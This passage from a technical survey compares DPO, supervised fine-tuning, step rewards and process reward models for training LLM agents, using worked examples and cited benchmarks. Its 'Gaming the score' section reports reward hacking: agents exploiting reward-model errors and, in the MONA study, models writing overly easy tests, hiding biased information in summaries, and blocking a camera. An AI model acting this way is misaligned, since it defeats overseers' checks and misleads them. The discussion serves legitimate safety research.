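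If the logits were independent, training on this pair would never lead to that outcome, because it raises A's logit and leaves C's unchanged. But a real model's actions share parameters, and the side effects can help or hurt. When Kim and colleagues trained a language model for one step on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more likely, while the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed. Training a real agent on A over D would therefore probably raise B too, which would help in this case.

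*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO lowered the average reward. The three responses had rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the two worse ones. After training, the best response was the least likely of the three, at 21%. When each pair was compared ten times instead, the average reward rose. DPO failed on the unbalanced data because the model couldn't set each response's probability separately, so it fit the most frequent comparison at the expense of the others. Agent data could easily have this imbalance if, for example, developers always pair the judge's first choice with its last.

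### Actions that begin with the same words

For actions of several tokens, *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the margin as a sum over the tokens:

$$m = \beta\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+_t \mid s, a^+_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+_t \mid s, a^+_{<t})} - \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^-_t \mid s, a^-_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-_t \mid s, a^-_{<t})}\right]$$

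If the two actions begin with the same tokens, those tokens add identical terms to both sums, and the terms cancel. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the gradient for each token's logit, and the two actions' gradients are also equal and opposite up to the first token where the actions differ.

Training on A over B therefore trains only the word where the queries differ, "bands" or "singer", and not the shared words "Andrew Wood". If the agent chooses word by word, with separate logits for each choice as in the SFT example, one step of the size used in the table raises A from 30% to 59% and lowers B from 40% to 11%, while C and D stay at exactly 20% and 10%.

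This can greatly reduce the dilution in SFT. In the earlier example of a 120-token tool call with a wrong year, the year might receive only 2% of SFT's push. If a preference pair contains two versions of that call, one with the right year and one with the wrong year, everything before the year cancels, and the year receives most of the push.

The advantage is smaller if the actions start to differ early. Agents usually write their reasoning before the command, so two independently sampled steps may differ within the first few words. After that point, DPO pushes up the probability of the preferred action's remaining tokens, much as SFT does, and pushes down the probability of the rejected action's. The same β applies to every token, whether it is part of a stock phrase or the year on which the search depends.

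A over D is such a pair, because A searches and D answers. Training on it raises searching over answering, and it also raises "Andrew" over "Mother" and "bands" over "singer". With these logits, it lowers B from 40% to 25% even though B isn't in the pair. So when the rejected action differs from A from the start, the other alternatives lose more probability than the table suggests.

When two responses share the same words after the point where they differ, those words don't cancel in the DPO loss, because they follow different text. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that DPO behaves as intended if the responses differ only in their last token, but that if they differ in the middle, training can make both less likely.

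### When the first update matches supervised training

DPO can start out more like SFT than the examples so far suggest. Chen and Yuille prove that when the rejected actions are random samples from the agent's starting policy, the average first DPO update to the logits is exactly β/2 times the SFT update, so the two methods begin by moving in the same direction.

The four-action example confirms this. The preferred action is always A, and the rejected action is A 30% of the time, B 40%, C 20% and D 10%. Pairing A with itself has no effect. Every other pair raises A by β/2 and lowers the rejected action by the same amount. In units of β/2, the average changes are therefore +0.70 for A, −0.40 for B, −0.20 for C and −0.10 for D, the same numbers as in the SFT table. Discarding the pairs of A with itself makes the average update larger but doesn't change its direction.

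Chen and Yuille state the result for a model with one logit per action, but it also holds for a real model with shared parameters. On average, raising the log probability of the policy's own random samples has no effect to first order:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

At the first update, every pair has the same weight, so the part of the gradient that lowers the probability of randomly sampled rejected actions averages to zero. Only the push towards the selected action remains. The rejected actions add noise to the gradient but don't change its average direction.

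SFT ignores the quality of the alternative actions, but its first update is the same as one that compares the selected action with actions sampled from the agent. Any lasting advantage of DPO must therefore come from choosing the rejected actions differently or from later updates.

The choice of rejected action can change the direction at once:

| Rejected action paired with A | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
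| Random sample from the starting policy | +0.70 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| The judge's last choice | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The most likely of four samples, excluding A | +1 | −0.88 | −0.10 | −0.02 |

Chen and Yuille use the rule in the last row for their agents and derive its separate gradient, which concentrates on the mistake the agent is most likely to make. In this state, the most likely alternative is B, which is hardly a mistake. The rule pushes B down relative to C and D even more than SFT does. A judge who ranks the alternatives can direct the push at D instead.

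### How later updates differ

After the first step, the two methods' gradients also shrink at different rates. SFT's gradient on the selected action's logit is 1 minus the action's probability, so it shrinks as the action becomes likely. DPO's gradient depends on σ(−*m*), which reflects how far the pair has moved from the reference policy.

Suppose the probability of A has reached 90% and those of the other three actions have shrunk in proportion. SFT's push on A has fallen from 0.70 to 0.10, or 14% of its initial strength. Under DPO, each pair comparing A with an alternative keeps 85% of its initial weight if β is 0.1, but only 9% if β is 1. A small β therefore lets training continue long after the agent has learned to choose A.

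With β = 0.1, σ(−*m*) falls from 0.5 to 0.1 only when the ratio between the two probabilities has grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. This is less extreme for long actions, since a threefold change at each of 20 tokens produces the same factor.

The fading weight helps keep training stable. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss without it, which raised the probability of the preferred reply and lowered that of the rejected one. On a summarization task, the model ended up repeating the word "when". A log probability has no lower limit, so a loss that always rewards lowering it can keep pushing it down indefinitely.

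The weight also directs training towards pairs that the agent has not yet separated. It depends on what the agent has learned so far, not on how strongly the judge preferred one action. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO gives every pair equal weight, which is right in the sense that DPO ignores the strength of the preference. If the judge always prefers A to B, the margin can grow without limit, just as it can for A and D, even though the best policy at β = 0.1 would choose B 44% of the time.

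As training goes on, SFT keeps pushing each alternative down according to its current probability, so it has little further effect on actions that have become rare. A fixed set of DPO pairs still contains the actions that were common at the start, even if the agent now rarely takes them. Chen and Yuille avoid this by sampling new rejected actions from the current agent in several rounds.

They also add an SFT term to the loss, with a weight of 0.5. With β at 0.008 and randomly sampled rejected actions, the preference term would supply less than 1% of the combined first update. Yet their agents did much better than agents trained only by supervised learning on the same expert data. This suggests that the benefit came from the choice of rejected actions and from later updates, when the SFT term had weakened.

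## Rewards for single steps

A step reward is a number that rates one action in a given state, so it can record how much better one action is than another. But researchers use the term for several different quantities, and some of these don't record the size of that difference, just as preference pairs don't.

### What the number measures

Some step rewards are scores fitted to preference pairs. Developers train a process reward model (PRM), *r*<sub>φ</sub>, to score the preferred action above the rejected one:

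$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^+,a^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(s,a^+) - r_\phi(s,a^-)\big)\right]$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, but it trains a separate scoring model and leaves the agent unchanged. The scores therefore have the same limits as DPO's margins. They can't be compared between states, and the gap between two scores reflects how consistently the judge chose one action over the other, not how much better that action is.

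Other step rewards estimate the action value. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, introduces a method called AgentPRM, in which the agent attempts each task many times. For every action in every state, he averages the final results of the runs that passed through it. This average, *Q̂*, lies between 0 and 1, and a model *Q*<sub>φ</sub> learns to predict it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{Q}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q}\log Q_\phi(s,a) + (1-\hat{Q})\log\big(1-Q_\phi(s,a)\big)\right]$$

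The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the average result. Unlike a score fitted to preference pairs, a prediction of 0.8 means the same thing in every state. However, an average over a few runs can be far from the true value.

Step rewards can also measure progress, which is how much an action changes the agent's expected return. The advantage measures this by subtracting the state value from the action value. Advantages and action values rank the actions within a state in the same order, but they can lead to different behaviour when training adds up the rewards over a whole run.

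Choudhury compared a model trained to predict action values with one trained on pairs of actions whose estimated values differed by at least a set amount. With 70,000 runs of data, the resulting agents did about equally well. He had expected the pairs to help, since judging an action against its alternatives seems easier than judging it alone. One explanation he offers is that pairs require several visits to the same state, which leaves far fewer states to learn from.

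### Ranking candidates at run time

The simplest way to use step rewards is to choose between actions without changing the policy. At each step, the agent samples several candidate actions, a reward model scores them, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. In the four-action example, taking the best of four samples, as ranked by their true action values, raises the agent's expected result from 0.65 to 0.79.

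Only the order of the scores matters here, so a model fitted to preference pairs can work as well as one that predicts action values. In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues estimated action values with a tree search, paired the actions on the best path with the lowest-valued alternatives, and used DPO on these pairs to train a small ranking model with 1.3 billion parameters. An action's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and under that model's reference policy. The ranking model also works with agents that are available only through an API and that developers cannot fine-tune. The model more than doubled one small agent's performance on WebShop and improved it by 75% on HotpotQA.

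How much ranking helps depends on the policy as well as the scores. After one round of training, Choudhury's agent solved 73.9% of ALFWorld tasks without ranking and 84.3% when it ranked 16 candidates per step. After three rounds, ranking only raised success from 88.1% to 91.0%. Sampling more candidates also makes it more likely that the reward model will score a bad one too highly, and Xiong and colleagues' search agent did worse when it sampled many.

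### Step rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The agent samples actions, and training raises or lowers the log probability of each in proportion to its advantage:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here *J* is the expected reward. The expression inside the brackets is the SFT gradient with a weight, and the weight can be negative.

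Most language agents train with a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a batch of samples can move the policy. For each sampled action, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

where π<sub>old</sub> is the policy that produced the sample. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage gets no further push once it is 20% more likely than when the agent sampled it.

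*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. PPO trains a second model to predict the state value. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead runs the agent several times on the same task, subtracts the group's mean reward from each run's reward, and usually divides by the standard deviation. If five of eight runs succeed, every action in the successful runs gets an advantage of +0.77 and every action in the failed runs gets −1.29. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. Step rewards let developers give different advantages to different actions in the same run.

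### The four actions with true values

When each action has its own logit, the average policy-gradient update to that logit is the action's probability times its advantage. The table applies this to the true action values and, for comparison, to a judge's scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, like those in the earlier table of records. The agent's average score is 0.65 in both cases.

| Training signal | A | B | C | D |
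|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on A | +0.70 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Policy gradient, true action values | +0.045 | +0.040 | −0.050 | −0.035 |
| Policy gradient, judge's scores | +0.075 | +0.060 | −0.070 | −0.065 |

With the true values, B rises almost as much as A, whereas SFT lowers B more than any other action. The policy-gradient numbers are small because each is a product of two fractions, but a higher learning rate can make up for that. If one step moves the logits by ten times the amounts in the second row, about as much as the SFT update does, the probabilities become 37%, 47%, 10% and 6%. The expected result rises to 0.71, compared with 0.69 after the SFT step. When the agent does not choose A, the share of guesses falls from 14% to 9%, whereas the SFT step raised it to 17%.

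Training makes B more likely until the agent's average result exceeds 0.75. B's advantage then turns negative, and training begins to lower the probability of B. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the agent would eventually choose A every time under both methods, but the other actions would disappear in a different order under each.

On average, final results provide the same information as the true action values, but with more noise. The second row equals 0.65 times the average update for SFT on successful runs, because both come from the same expected outcomes. If training uses the final result of a single run minus 0.65 as the advantage, the variance of the update in this state is almost seven times as large as with the true values, so training would need almost seven times as many samples for the same precision. But developers never have the true values, and estimating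 them from rollouts takes additional runs.

Step rewards still can't directly reinforce actions that the agent never samples. Suppose a search for Malfunkshun's former members would succeed 95% of the time, but the agent never writes that query. The query never receives a reward, although training on similar queries may make it more likely. Choudhury found two ways to reduce this problem. When half of the training states came from an expert's runs, the first round of training reached 82% success on ALFWorld instead of 73.9%. When he added an instruction to try different strategies during training, it reached 84%.

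Training also ignores any quality that the score does not measure. Action values based on correct answers give credit to lucky guesses and useless searches, just as outcome supervision does. The judge's scores in the table are better here because they push D down more strongly for being unsupported. But they would still not penalize a query for exposing a customer's private data unless the judge's instructions cover privacy.

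### When step rewards preserve the best outcome

An agent that earns the highest total step reward may not get the best final result. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state the condition under which it does. Let *Q*\*<sub>step</sub>(*s*, *a*) be the highest expected total of step rewards that the agent can collect from state *s* onward if it starts with action *a*. Let *Q*\*<sub>final</sub>(*s*, *a*) be the best expected final result after the same action. Every policy that maximises step rewards also maximises the final result if and only if

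$$\arg\max_a Q^*_{\text{step}}(s,a) \subseteq \arg\max_a Q^*_{\text{final}}(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

Every action that is best for the total step reward must also be best for the final result. This nearly restates the goal, but it shows that the totals matter and that a reward can rate each step sensibly and still fail.

Suppose a search agent already has good evidence. If it answers now, it succeeds 90% of the time. If it searches once more, it succeeds 85% of the time, because the extra page sometimes confuses it. Its current policy chooses each option half the time, so the state value is 0.875.

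| Choice | Final result | Total if rewards are action values | Total if rewards are advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.025 |
| Search again, then answer | 0.85 | 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.70 | −0.025 + 0 = −0.025 |

With action values as rewards, the agent earns almost twice as much by searching again, because it collects a high value at every extra step. With advantages as rewards, the totals differ by 0.05, the same as the difference between the final results.

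*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves this more generally. Maximising the total advantage, measured against any fixed policy, also maximises the expected final result, because the two differ only by a constant. The paper also gives an example of a task in which maximising total action values loses at least a third of the attainable reward. This problem affects methods that add up action values over a run, but not AgentPRM, which only compares actions within the same state.

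Potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999, is another safe way to reward single steps. Developers choose any function Φ of the state that is zero at the end of the task, keep the final reward, and add Φ(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>t</sub>) to each step. When the added terms are summed from step *t* to the end of the run, everything cancels except −Φ(*s*<sub>t</sub>). This remainder is the same for every action in that state, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. The best policy therefore stays the same even if Φ is badly chosen, though learning may be slower.

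Wu and colleagues show that errors in the step rewards don't change which action is best as long as every action's total is off by less than half the gap between the best action and the next best. The gap between A and B is 0.05, so each total must be off by less than 0.025. Errors of 0.025 or more seem hard to avoid in practice, but if they only make the agent choose B over A, the total is just 0.05 lower.

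They tested the condition in a small artificial task, where an agent can take noisy tool readings, each at a penalty, before naming a hidden target. The task is simple enough to compute the best policy exactly. Agents trained on the final outcome behaved most like that policy, while agents rewarded for the immediate gain from each reading behaved most like a planner that looks only one step ahead. The researchers then gave each action credit for a share of the later step rewards. As they raised the share, the agents moved towards the best policy, and they changed little after the share passed about 0.9, where violations of the condition disappeared. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model given the task in ordinary language showed the same contrast between outcome rewards and one-step rewards. These tests used hand-written rewards, so they don't show how often learned reward models violate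 the condition.

### Step rewards made from final results

Several recent methods produce step rewards without human step labels. Choudhury's AgentPRM repeats a cycle of collecting runs, fitting a reward model that estimates the value of each action, and training the agent against that model. Over three rounds, its 3-billion-parameter agent improved from 64.9% to 88.1% on ALFWorld. However, each training step uses the reward model only to pick the better of two sampled actions, then trains the agent on that pair with DPO. The training signal therefore omits the difference between the two actions' estimated values.

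The *implicit step rewards* of Liu and colleagues, in a method they call iStar, come from comparing whole runs. A second model, π<sub>φ</sub>, trains with DPO on pairs of successful and failed runs. The reward for an action is

$$r_\phi(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

so an action earns a positive reward if training on successful runs made it more likely. The method standardises these rewards over all steps in a group of runs and adds them to the usual advantage for the whole run. On WebShop, success rose from 77.4% with outcome rewards alone to 86.5%. On a visual version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, it rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. In a test with one random seed, rewarding whole steps worked better than rewarding single tokens, with 89.1% success on WebShop against 82.0%.

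The loss for π<sub>φ</sub> constrains only the sum of the rewards over each run. With only one pair of runs as data, moving reward from a run's second step to its third wouldn't change the loss. The model can assign credit to particular steps only because many runs share some actions and differ in others, and because it generalises between similar states. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) claimed in an earlier version of the paper, *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, that the rewards are a form of potential-based shaping and therefore preserve the best policies. In the main text of the final version, they claim only that the loss is equivalent to fitting a step-wise reward to preferences between runs. This narrower claim is easier to defend, because rewards whose sum matches the preferences can still be wrong for individual steps.

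*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) joins different runs of a task into a graph through the states they share, then finds the smallest number of steps, *d*, from each state to a successful ending. A state's potential is γ<sup>*d*</sup>, or zero if no path leads to success, and an action's reward is the change in potential. With γ = 0.9, moving from three steps away to two earns 0.81 − 0.73 = +0.08. An action in a failed run can therefore earn a positive reward if another run succeeded from the state that action led to.

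On ALFWorld, the 3-billion-parameter agent reached 75.5% success, compared with 49.2% for GRPO and 64.6% for a method that also compares actions within shared states but scores each action only by the runs that contain it. On search tasks, where states have to be matched by similarity of meaning, accuracy was only about two points higher than with the second of these methods. The distances also ignore probability, so a path that worked once through luck counts as much as a reliable one. In an environment with chance events, the potential is therefore only an upper limit on how well the agent can be expected to do.

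RewardFlow standardises rewards separately in each state, which can hide how much better one action is than another. Suppose two runs visit the same state, and the step rewards equal the true action values. If the runs take actions A and B, with values of 0.80 and 0.75, the standardised advantages are +1 and −1. If they take A and D, with values of 0.80 and 0.30, the advantages are also +1 and −1. iStar standardises over all steps in a group, so actions with similar values get similar advantages.

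Both methods keep the reward for the final result. Step rewards can help greatly when added to that reward, but they can fail when used alone. When Feng and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter agent on step-level advantages alone, it solved only 7.0% of ALFWorld tasks, less than the untrained model's 13.5%. With outcome advantages alone, it solved 59.4%. One likely reason for the poor result with step-level advantages is that an action gets none if no other action is available for comparison in its state.

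The last of these designs requires no new training. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare a model that has already gone through reinforcement learning with the reference policy it started from. The best policy has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, except that over several steps the action value takes the place of the reward. This gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

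They call this quantity the *progress advantage*. Here the action value and *V* include the penalty for leaving the reference policy, so *V* is not the plain average result. In the four-action example with β = 0.1, the formula gives +0.06 for A, +0.01 for B, −0.34 for C and −0.44 for D. The differences between these numbers equal the differences between the true action values.

The equation assumes that training found the best policy, which is unlikely to be exactly true of any real model. Even so, using progress advantage to choose one of eight complete runs gave one model an average success rate of 62.1% over four benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for a random choice. Most of the gain came from WebShop and an airline customer-service task. On a benchmark of general tool use, the method did worse than a single run without random sampling. Oh and colleagues also chose the rule for combining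 token scores separately for each task, though they report that a fixed rule still beat the other methods.

### Whether step labels add information

Jia and colleagues object to the common belief that learning from outcomes is fundamentally harder than learning from step labels. They consider a fixed set of runs in which the true reward is a sum of step rewards, but the data show only the total. A learner can fit a step-reward model whose predictions add up to the observed totals and then use any method designed for step labels. The resulting error is at most of the order of

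$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log |\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of runs, and |ℛ| is the number of reward models under consideration. *C* measures coverage, meaning how much more often the new policy takes any action in any state than the policy that collected the data.

The proof shows that, in states that many runs visit, errors in different steps can't often cancel and leave the total correct. If the error before such a state varied from run to run, the error after it would have to vary in exactly the opposite way to cancel it. But what happens after the state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so some of the totals would be wrong.

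That argument requires different runs to reach the same state. A language agent's state contains its whole history, so two runs that differ once never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that treat each token as an action, where coverage of single actions becomes coverage of whole runs. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten actions, the coverage factor for the whole run is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. Their result is therefore most relevant when different histories lead to equivalent situations, such as the same shop page or the same arrangement of objects.

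The formula also allows a large gap in practice, because keeping the error constant as runs get longer can take data in proportion to *H*³. A task with ten times as many steps might therefore need a thousand times as many runs. This is an upper limit, and real tasks may need much less. The result covers only data collected in advance, while most agents in this section collect new runs as they train.

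Still, recent experiments partly support the objection. iStar and RewardFlow derive useful step rewards from final results alone, which suggests that much of the advantage of step rewards comes from using the same information more efficiently. The objection doesn't apply to a judge that measures something the outcome leaves out, such as whether the agent had evidence for its answer.

### Gaming the score

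Agents trained with reinforcement learning tend to exploit the reward model's mistakes. When Choudhury trained an agent for too long against a reward model fitted to 10,000 runs, its success rate fell from 82% to 70% while its average step reward kept rising. He tried training several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree when the agent exploited one of them, but all their scores rose together. A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the agent's behaviour moves away from the runs used to fit the model. Keeping the agent close to its previous policy and refitting the reward model to new runs helped.

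The main safety objection to step rewards is that reinforcement learning raises the probability of any action that scores well, even if the score is wrong. SFT also copies the judge's mistakes when they are among the selected actions, but it doesn't search for new ones. Suppose an agent takes a useless action once in a thousand times, and the score wrongly rates it 1.0, above A's 0.80. If the judge makes the same mistake and developers fine-tune on the best of four samples, the useless action makes up 0.4% of the training data. The policy that maximises the score minus a KL penalty with weight β takes it 1% of the time if β is 0.1, 11% if β is 0.05, and 99% if β is 0.02.

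Imitation loses much of this protection if developers repeat it. If the agent learns to match the highest-scoring of its own four samples exactly and then generates the next batch, the useless action's share grows to 64% after five rounds. The danger depends on how strongly the whole procedure selects for high scores, and a supervised loss limits that selection only when the data stay fixed. Ranking candidates at run time also selects for overrated actions, but the agent doesn't learn from them, so the effect ends when developers turn the ranking off.

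Step rewards may also be safer than outcome rewards in one respect. An agent trained on outcomes can learn an early action that seems harmless but prepares a later exploit, because the reward for the exploit also reinforces the preparation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes to prevent this through "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer rates each action by how useful it seems for the future, and training optimises each step only for that approval and any immediate reward, ignoring rewards from later steps. The agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a later exploit unless the overseer approves of the preparation itself.

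The MONA paper tested the method in three small environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on the program passing those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy, while MONA avoided this. In the second, a model summarised loan applications and then made decisions from the summaries, with a reward that favoured a forbidden bias. Ordinary training led it to hide the relevant information in the summaries, and MONA did not. In the third, an agent moved boxes in view of a camera, and ordinary training taught it to block the camera to collect more reward than its designers intended.

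MONA is deliberately designed without the guarantee that step rewards lead to the highest outcome reward. That guarantee is desirable only when the outcome reward is right, and the outcome reward in these environments was wrong. However, the agent cannot learn a good long-term strategy from its results if the overseer does not see the strategy's value in advance. On the Mother Love Bone question, an overseer can easily see that searching for Andrew Wood's earlier bands is useful. In a long software task, an unusual first step may look pointless until the final tests pass, and an agent trained with MONA would have little reason to take it. MONA also does not prevent exploits that fit within a single step, such as a query worded to impress the overseer.

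## Experiments that change the training method and keep the labels

Changing the training method usually changes the data too, which makes methods hard to compare. *R1-Searcher* (2025) reports that search agents trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than agents trained by SFT, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. The SFT agents relied more on knowledge stored in the model, and their queries were less relevant and came at worse moments. Either the method or the data could explain the gap, because the SFT agents learned from a fixed set of written examples, 4,268 of which included a search, while the reinforcement learning agents were rewarded for the results of their own searches.

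Three studies come closer to a fair test because each collected one set of judgements of single steps and used it to train agents in more than one way.

### Three uses of one set of rankings

Xiong and colleagues collected their GPT-4o rankings from successful runs of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 questions. In one arm, they trained the model on the top-ranked actions with SFT, and in another, on pairs of better and worse actions with DPO. In a third, they left the agent unchanged and used a PRM trained on the rankings to choose among its candidate actions at run time.

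The researchers did this for several agents that use the same base model but follow different instructions. The *Direct* agent answers without searching. *ReAct* uses the standard loop, and *Search-o1* also summarises the documents it finds. *ReSearch* drafts an answer, identifies claims in it that the retrieved text does not support, and searches for evidence on them.

The table gives average scores from the earlier version of the paper. They cover HotpotQA, two similar question sets, 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The MedQA score is based on the number of correct answers. The other three use F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with the reference. If the reference is "Malfunkshun", the answer "The band was Malfunkshun" scores only 0.5.

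| Agent | Untrained | SFT | DPO | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 33.1 | 38.9 | 35.3 | 32.5 |
| ReAct | 45.0 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 56.5 |
| Search-o1 | 51.8 | 55.2 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| ReSearch | 54.7 | 56.5 | 58.8 | 62.4 |

SFT beats DPO by 3.6 points for the agent that acts only once, but DPO wins by 2.3 to 3.2 points for the agents that search.

Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so its score has a standard error of about four points, which adds about one point of error to the average. A lead of two or three points for a single agent is therefore weak evidence. DPO's lead across all three searching agents is more convincing, although the agents share a base model, a judge and test questions.

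### Why one step might differ from several

Xiong and colleagues attribute DPO's lead to its use of rejected actions. They think that comparing good actions with bad ones helps the model produce better intermediate steps, and that only the searching agents take intermediate steps.

Neither loss depends on the number of steps in a run, so during training a longer run only supplies more states. When the agent acts, however, a longer run gives it more chances to make a mistake. In the four-action example, the agent initially guesses "Green River" 10% of the time. One SFT update lowers this to 8%, and one DPO update on the pair A over D lowers it to 2.5%. Suppose the agent faces a similar choice five times in a row. The chance that it guesses at least once is 41% before training, 34% after the SFT update and 12% after the DPO update. The gap between SFT and DPO grows from 5.5 percentage points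 on one choice to 22 over five. The exact figures depend on the learning rates, but the widening gap supports the explanation.

However, the Direct agent differs from the others in more than its number of steps. Its only action is an answer, and F1 penalises extra words, so SFT on short answers could raise its score just by teaching it to be brief. DPO would teach brevity less well if both answers in a pair were equally brief. SFT's lead might then be unrelated to the number of steps.

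GPT-4o also has no retrieved text to check the Direct agent's answers against. This may be why the agent scored slightly lower with the PRM, which learned from GPT-4o's rankings, than the untrained version did. Comparing the methods on an agent that can search only once could separate these explanations.

### The price of choosing at run time

The PRM gives the best result for every searching agent, 2.8 to 4.9 points above DPO, but it uses more compute. If an agent considers ten candidates per step, it has to generate all ten and a second model has to score them, while the SFT and DPO agents generate only one action per step.

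Extra samples don't help without good scores. On HotpotQA, choosing randomly among the candidates gave an F1 of 42.8, compared with 56.8 when choosing by PRM score. But the PRM also needs extra samples to choose among, so a fair comparison should give the competing method the same number. For example, a DPO agent could attempt each question ten times and return its most common answer.

Developers can combine DPO with a PRM. In the later version of the paper, which renames the ReSearch agent Re²Search, DPO raised the agent's F1 on HotpotQA from 44.9 to 55.2. Adding a PRM to choose the trained agent's actions raised it to 60.2.

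The benefit of more candidates levels off. On MedQA, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 71.2% as the number of candidates rose from 15 to 20. Overrated actions may have caused the drop, but it amounts to about 20 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions and could easily be chance.

The later version also added PPO training. For the searching agents, DPO and PPO generally did better than SFT, and Xiong and colleagues judged DPO the most effective of the three. PPO is harder to compare fairly because it samples new actions during training, which the original rankings don't cover. Another model has to score those actions, and errors in its scores can worsen PPO's results.

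Small training sets probably don't explain these results. The Re²Search agent improved significantly on three of the four question sets with only 250 training samples, and its gains leveled off as the data grew.

### Choosing between two visible actions

*Agentic Critical Training* tests the methods on its task of picking the better of two actions. For each state in an expert's run, the researchers sampled one action from the untrained model and paired it with the expert's action, unless the two were identical. The prompt shows the pair in random order, and the model reasons about the choice before writing out the action it prefers.

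The model earns a reward of 1 for writing the expert's action. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, it earns 0.1 for any other action that the environment allows. On every benchmark, it loses 0.5 if it leaves out the tags that mark its choice. The method assumes that the expert's action is better than the alternative and uses no judge to compare them, so it also penalises an alternative that would have worked just as well.

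This is the first of three training stages, followed by SFT on the expert's actions and then reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The finished agent writes its own actions and is never given a pair of candidates.

The control experiments all use Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They change the first stage and keep the pairs and later stages the same. The *supervised choice* control uses SFT to train the model to write the better action, without reasoning. The DPO control treats the expert's action as preferred and the sampled action as rejected. Another control keeps reinforcement learning but removes the instruction to reason.

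| First stage | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | WebShop | ScienceWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 ± 1.5 | 90.8 ± 0.7 | 39.5 ± 1.1 | 30.5 ± 0.5 | 63.8 |
| Supervised choice | 94.8 ± 1.3 | 92.8 ± 1.4 | 37.7 ± 1.5 | 30.1 ± 0.2 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 93.6 ± 0.6 | 90.1 ± 1.5 | 41.4 ± 1.0 | 33.6 ± 0.3 | 64.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, no reasoning | 94.5 ± 0.7 | 92.5 ± 0.6 | 38.5 ± 2.5 | 28.1 ± 2.3 | 63.4 |
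| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 96.2 ± 0.7 | 91.5 ± 0.4 | 42.8 ± 0.6 | 34.6 ± 0.3 | 66.3 |

The spreads are standard deviations over three evaluations of the same trained agent. They don't include variation between training runs, so the true uncertainty is larger.

On ALFWorld, one task is worth about 0.7 points. Reinforcement learning with reasoning leads supervised choice by two tasks in the familiar setting and trails it by fewer than two in the new one. Both gaps are within noise. DPO comes last of the three in both settings, but is at most four tasks behind the leader.

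The differences are larger on WebShop and ScienceWorld. Supervised choice trails reinforcement learning with reasoning by 5.1 and 4.5 points, respectively, and trails DPO by 3.7 and 3.5. These gaps are much larger than the evaluation noise.

DPO and reinforcement learning with reasoning have much closer scores. Their 1.4-point gap on WebShop could be noise. Their 1.1-point gap on ScienceWorld is large compared with the spreads but small compared with the changes that training can cause. The ScienceWorld score of the agent with no first stage fell from 30.5 to 20.1 after three more passes of reinforcement learning. A one-point gap between two separately trained agents is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

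### What the reasoning adds

Only the best-scoring version also trained the model's reasoning, so its score doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes better use of the pairs than supervised training. Without reasoning, reinforcement learning and supervised choice score within noise of each other on every benchmark, and their averages are almost the same as with no first stage.

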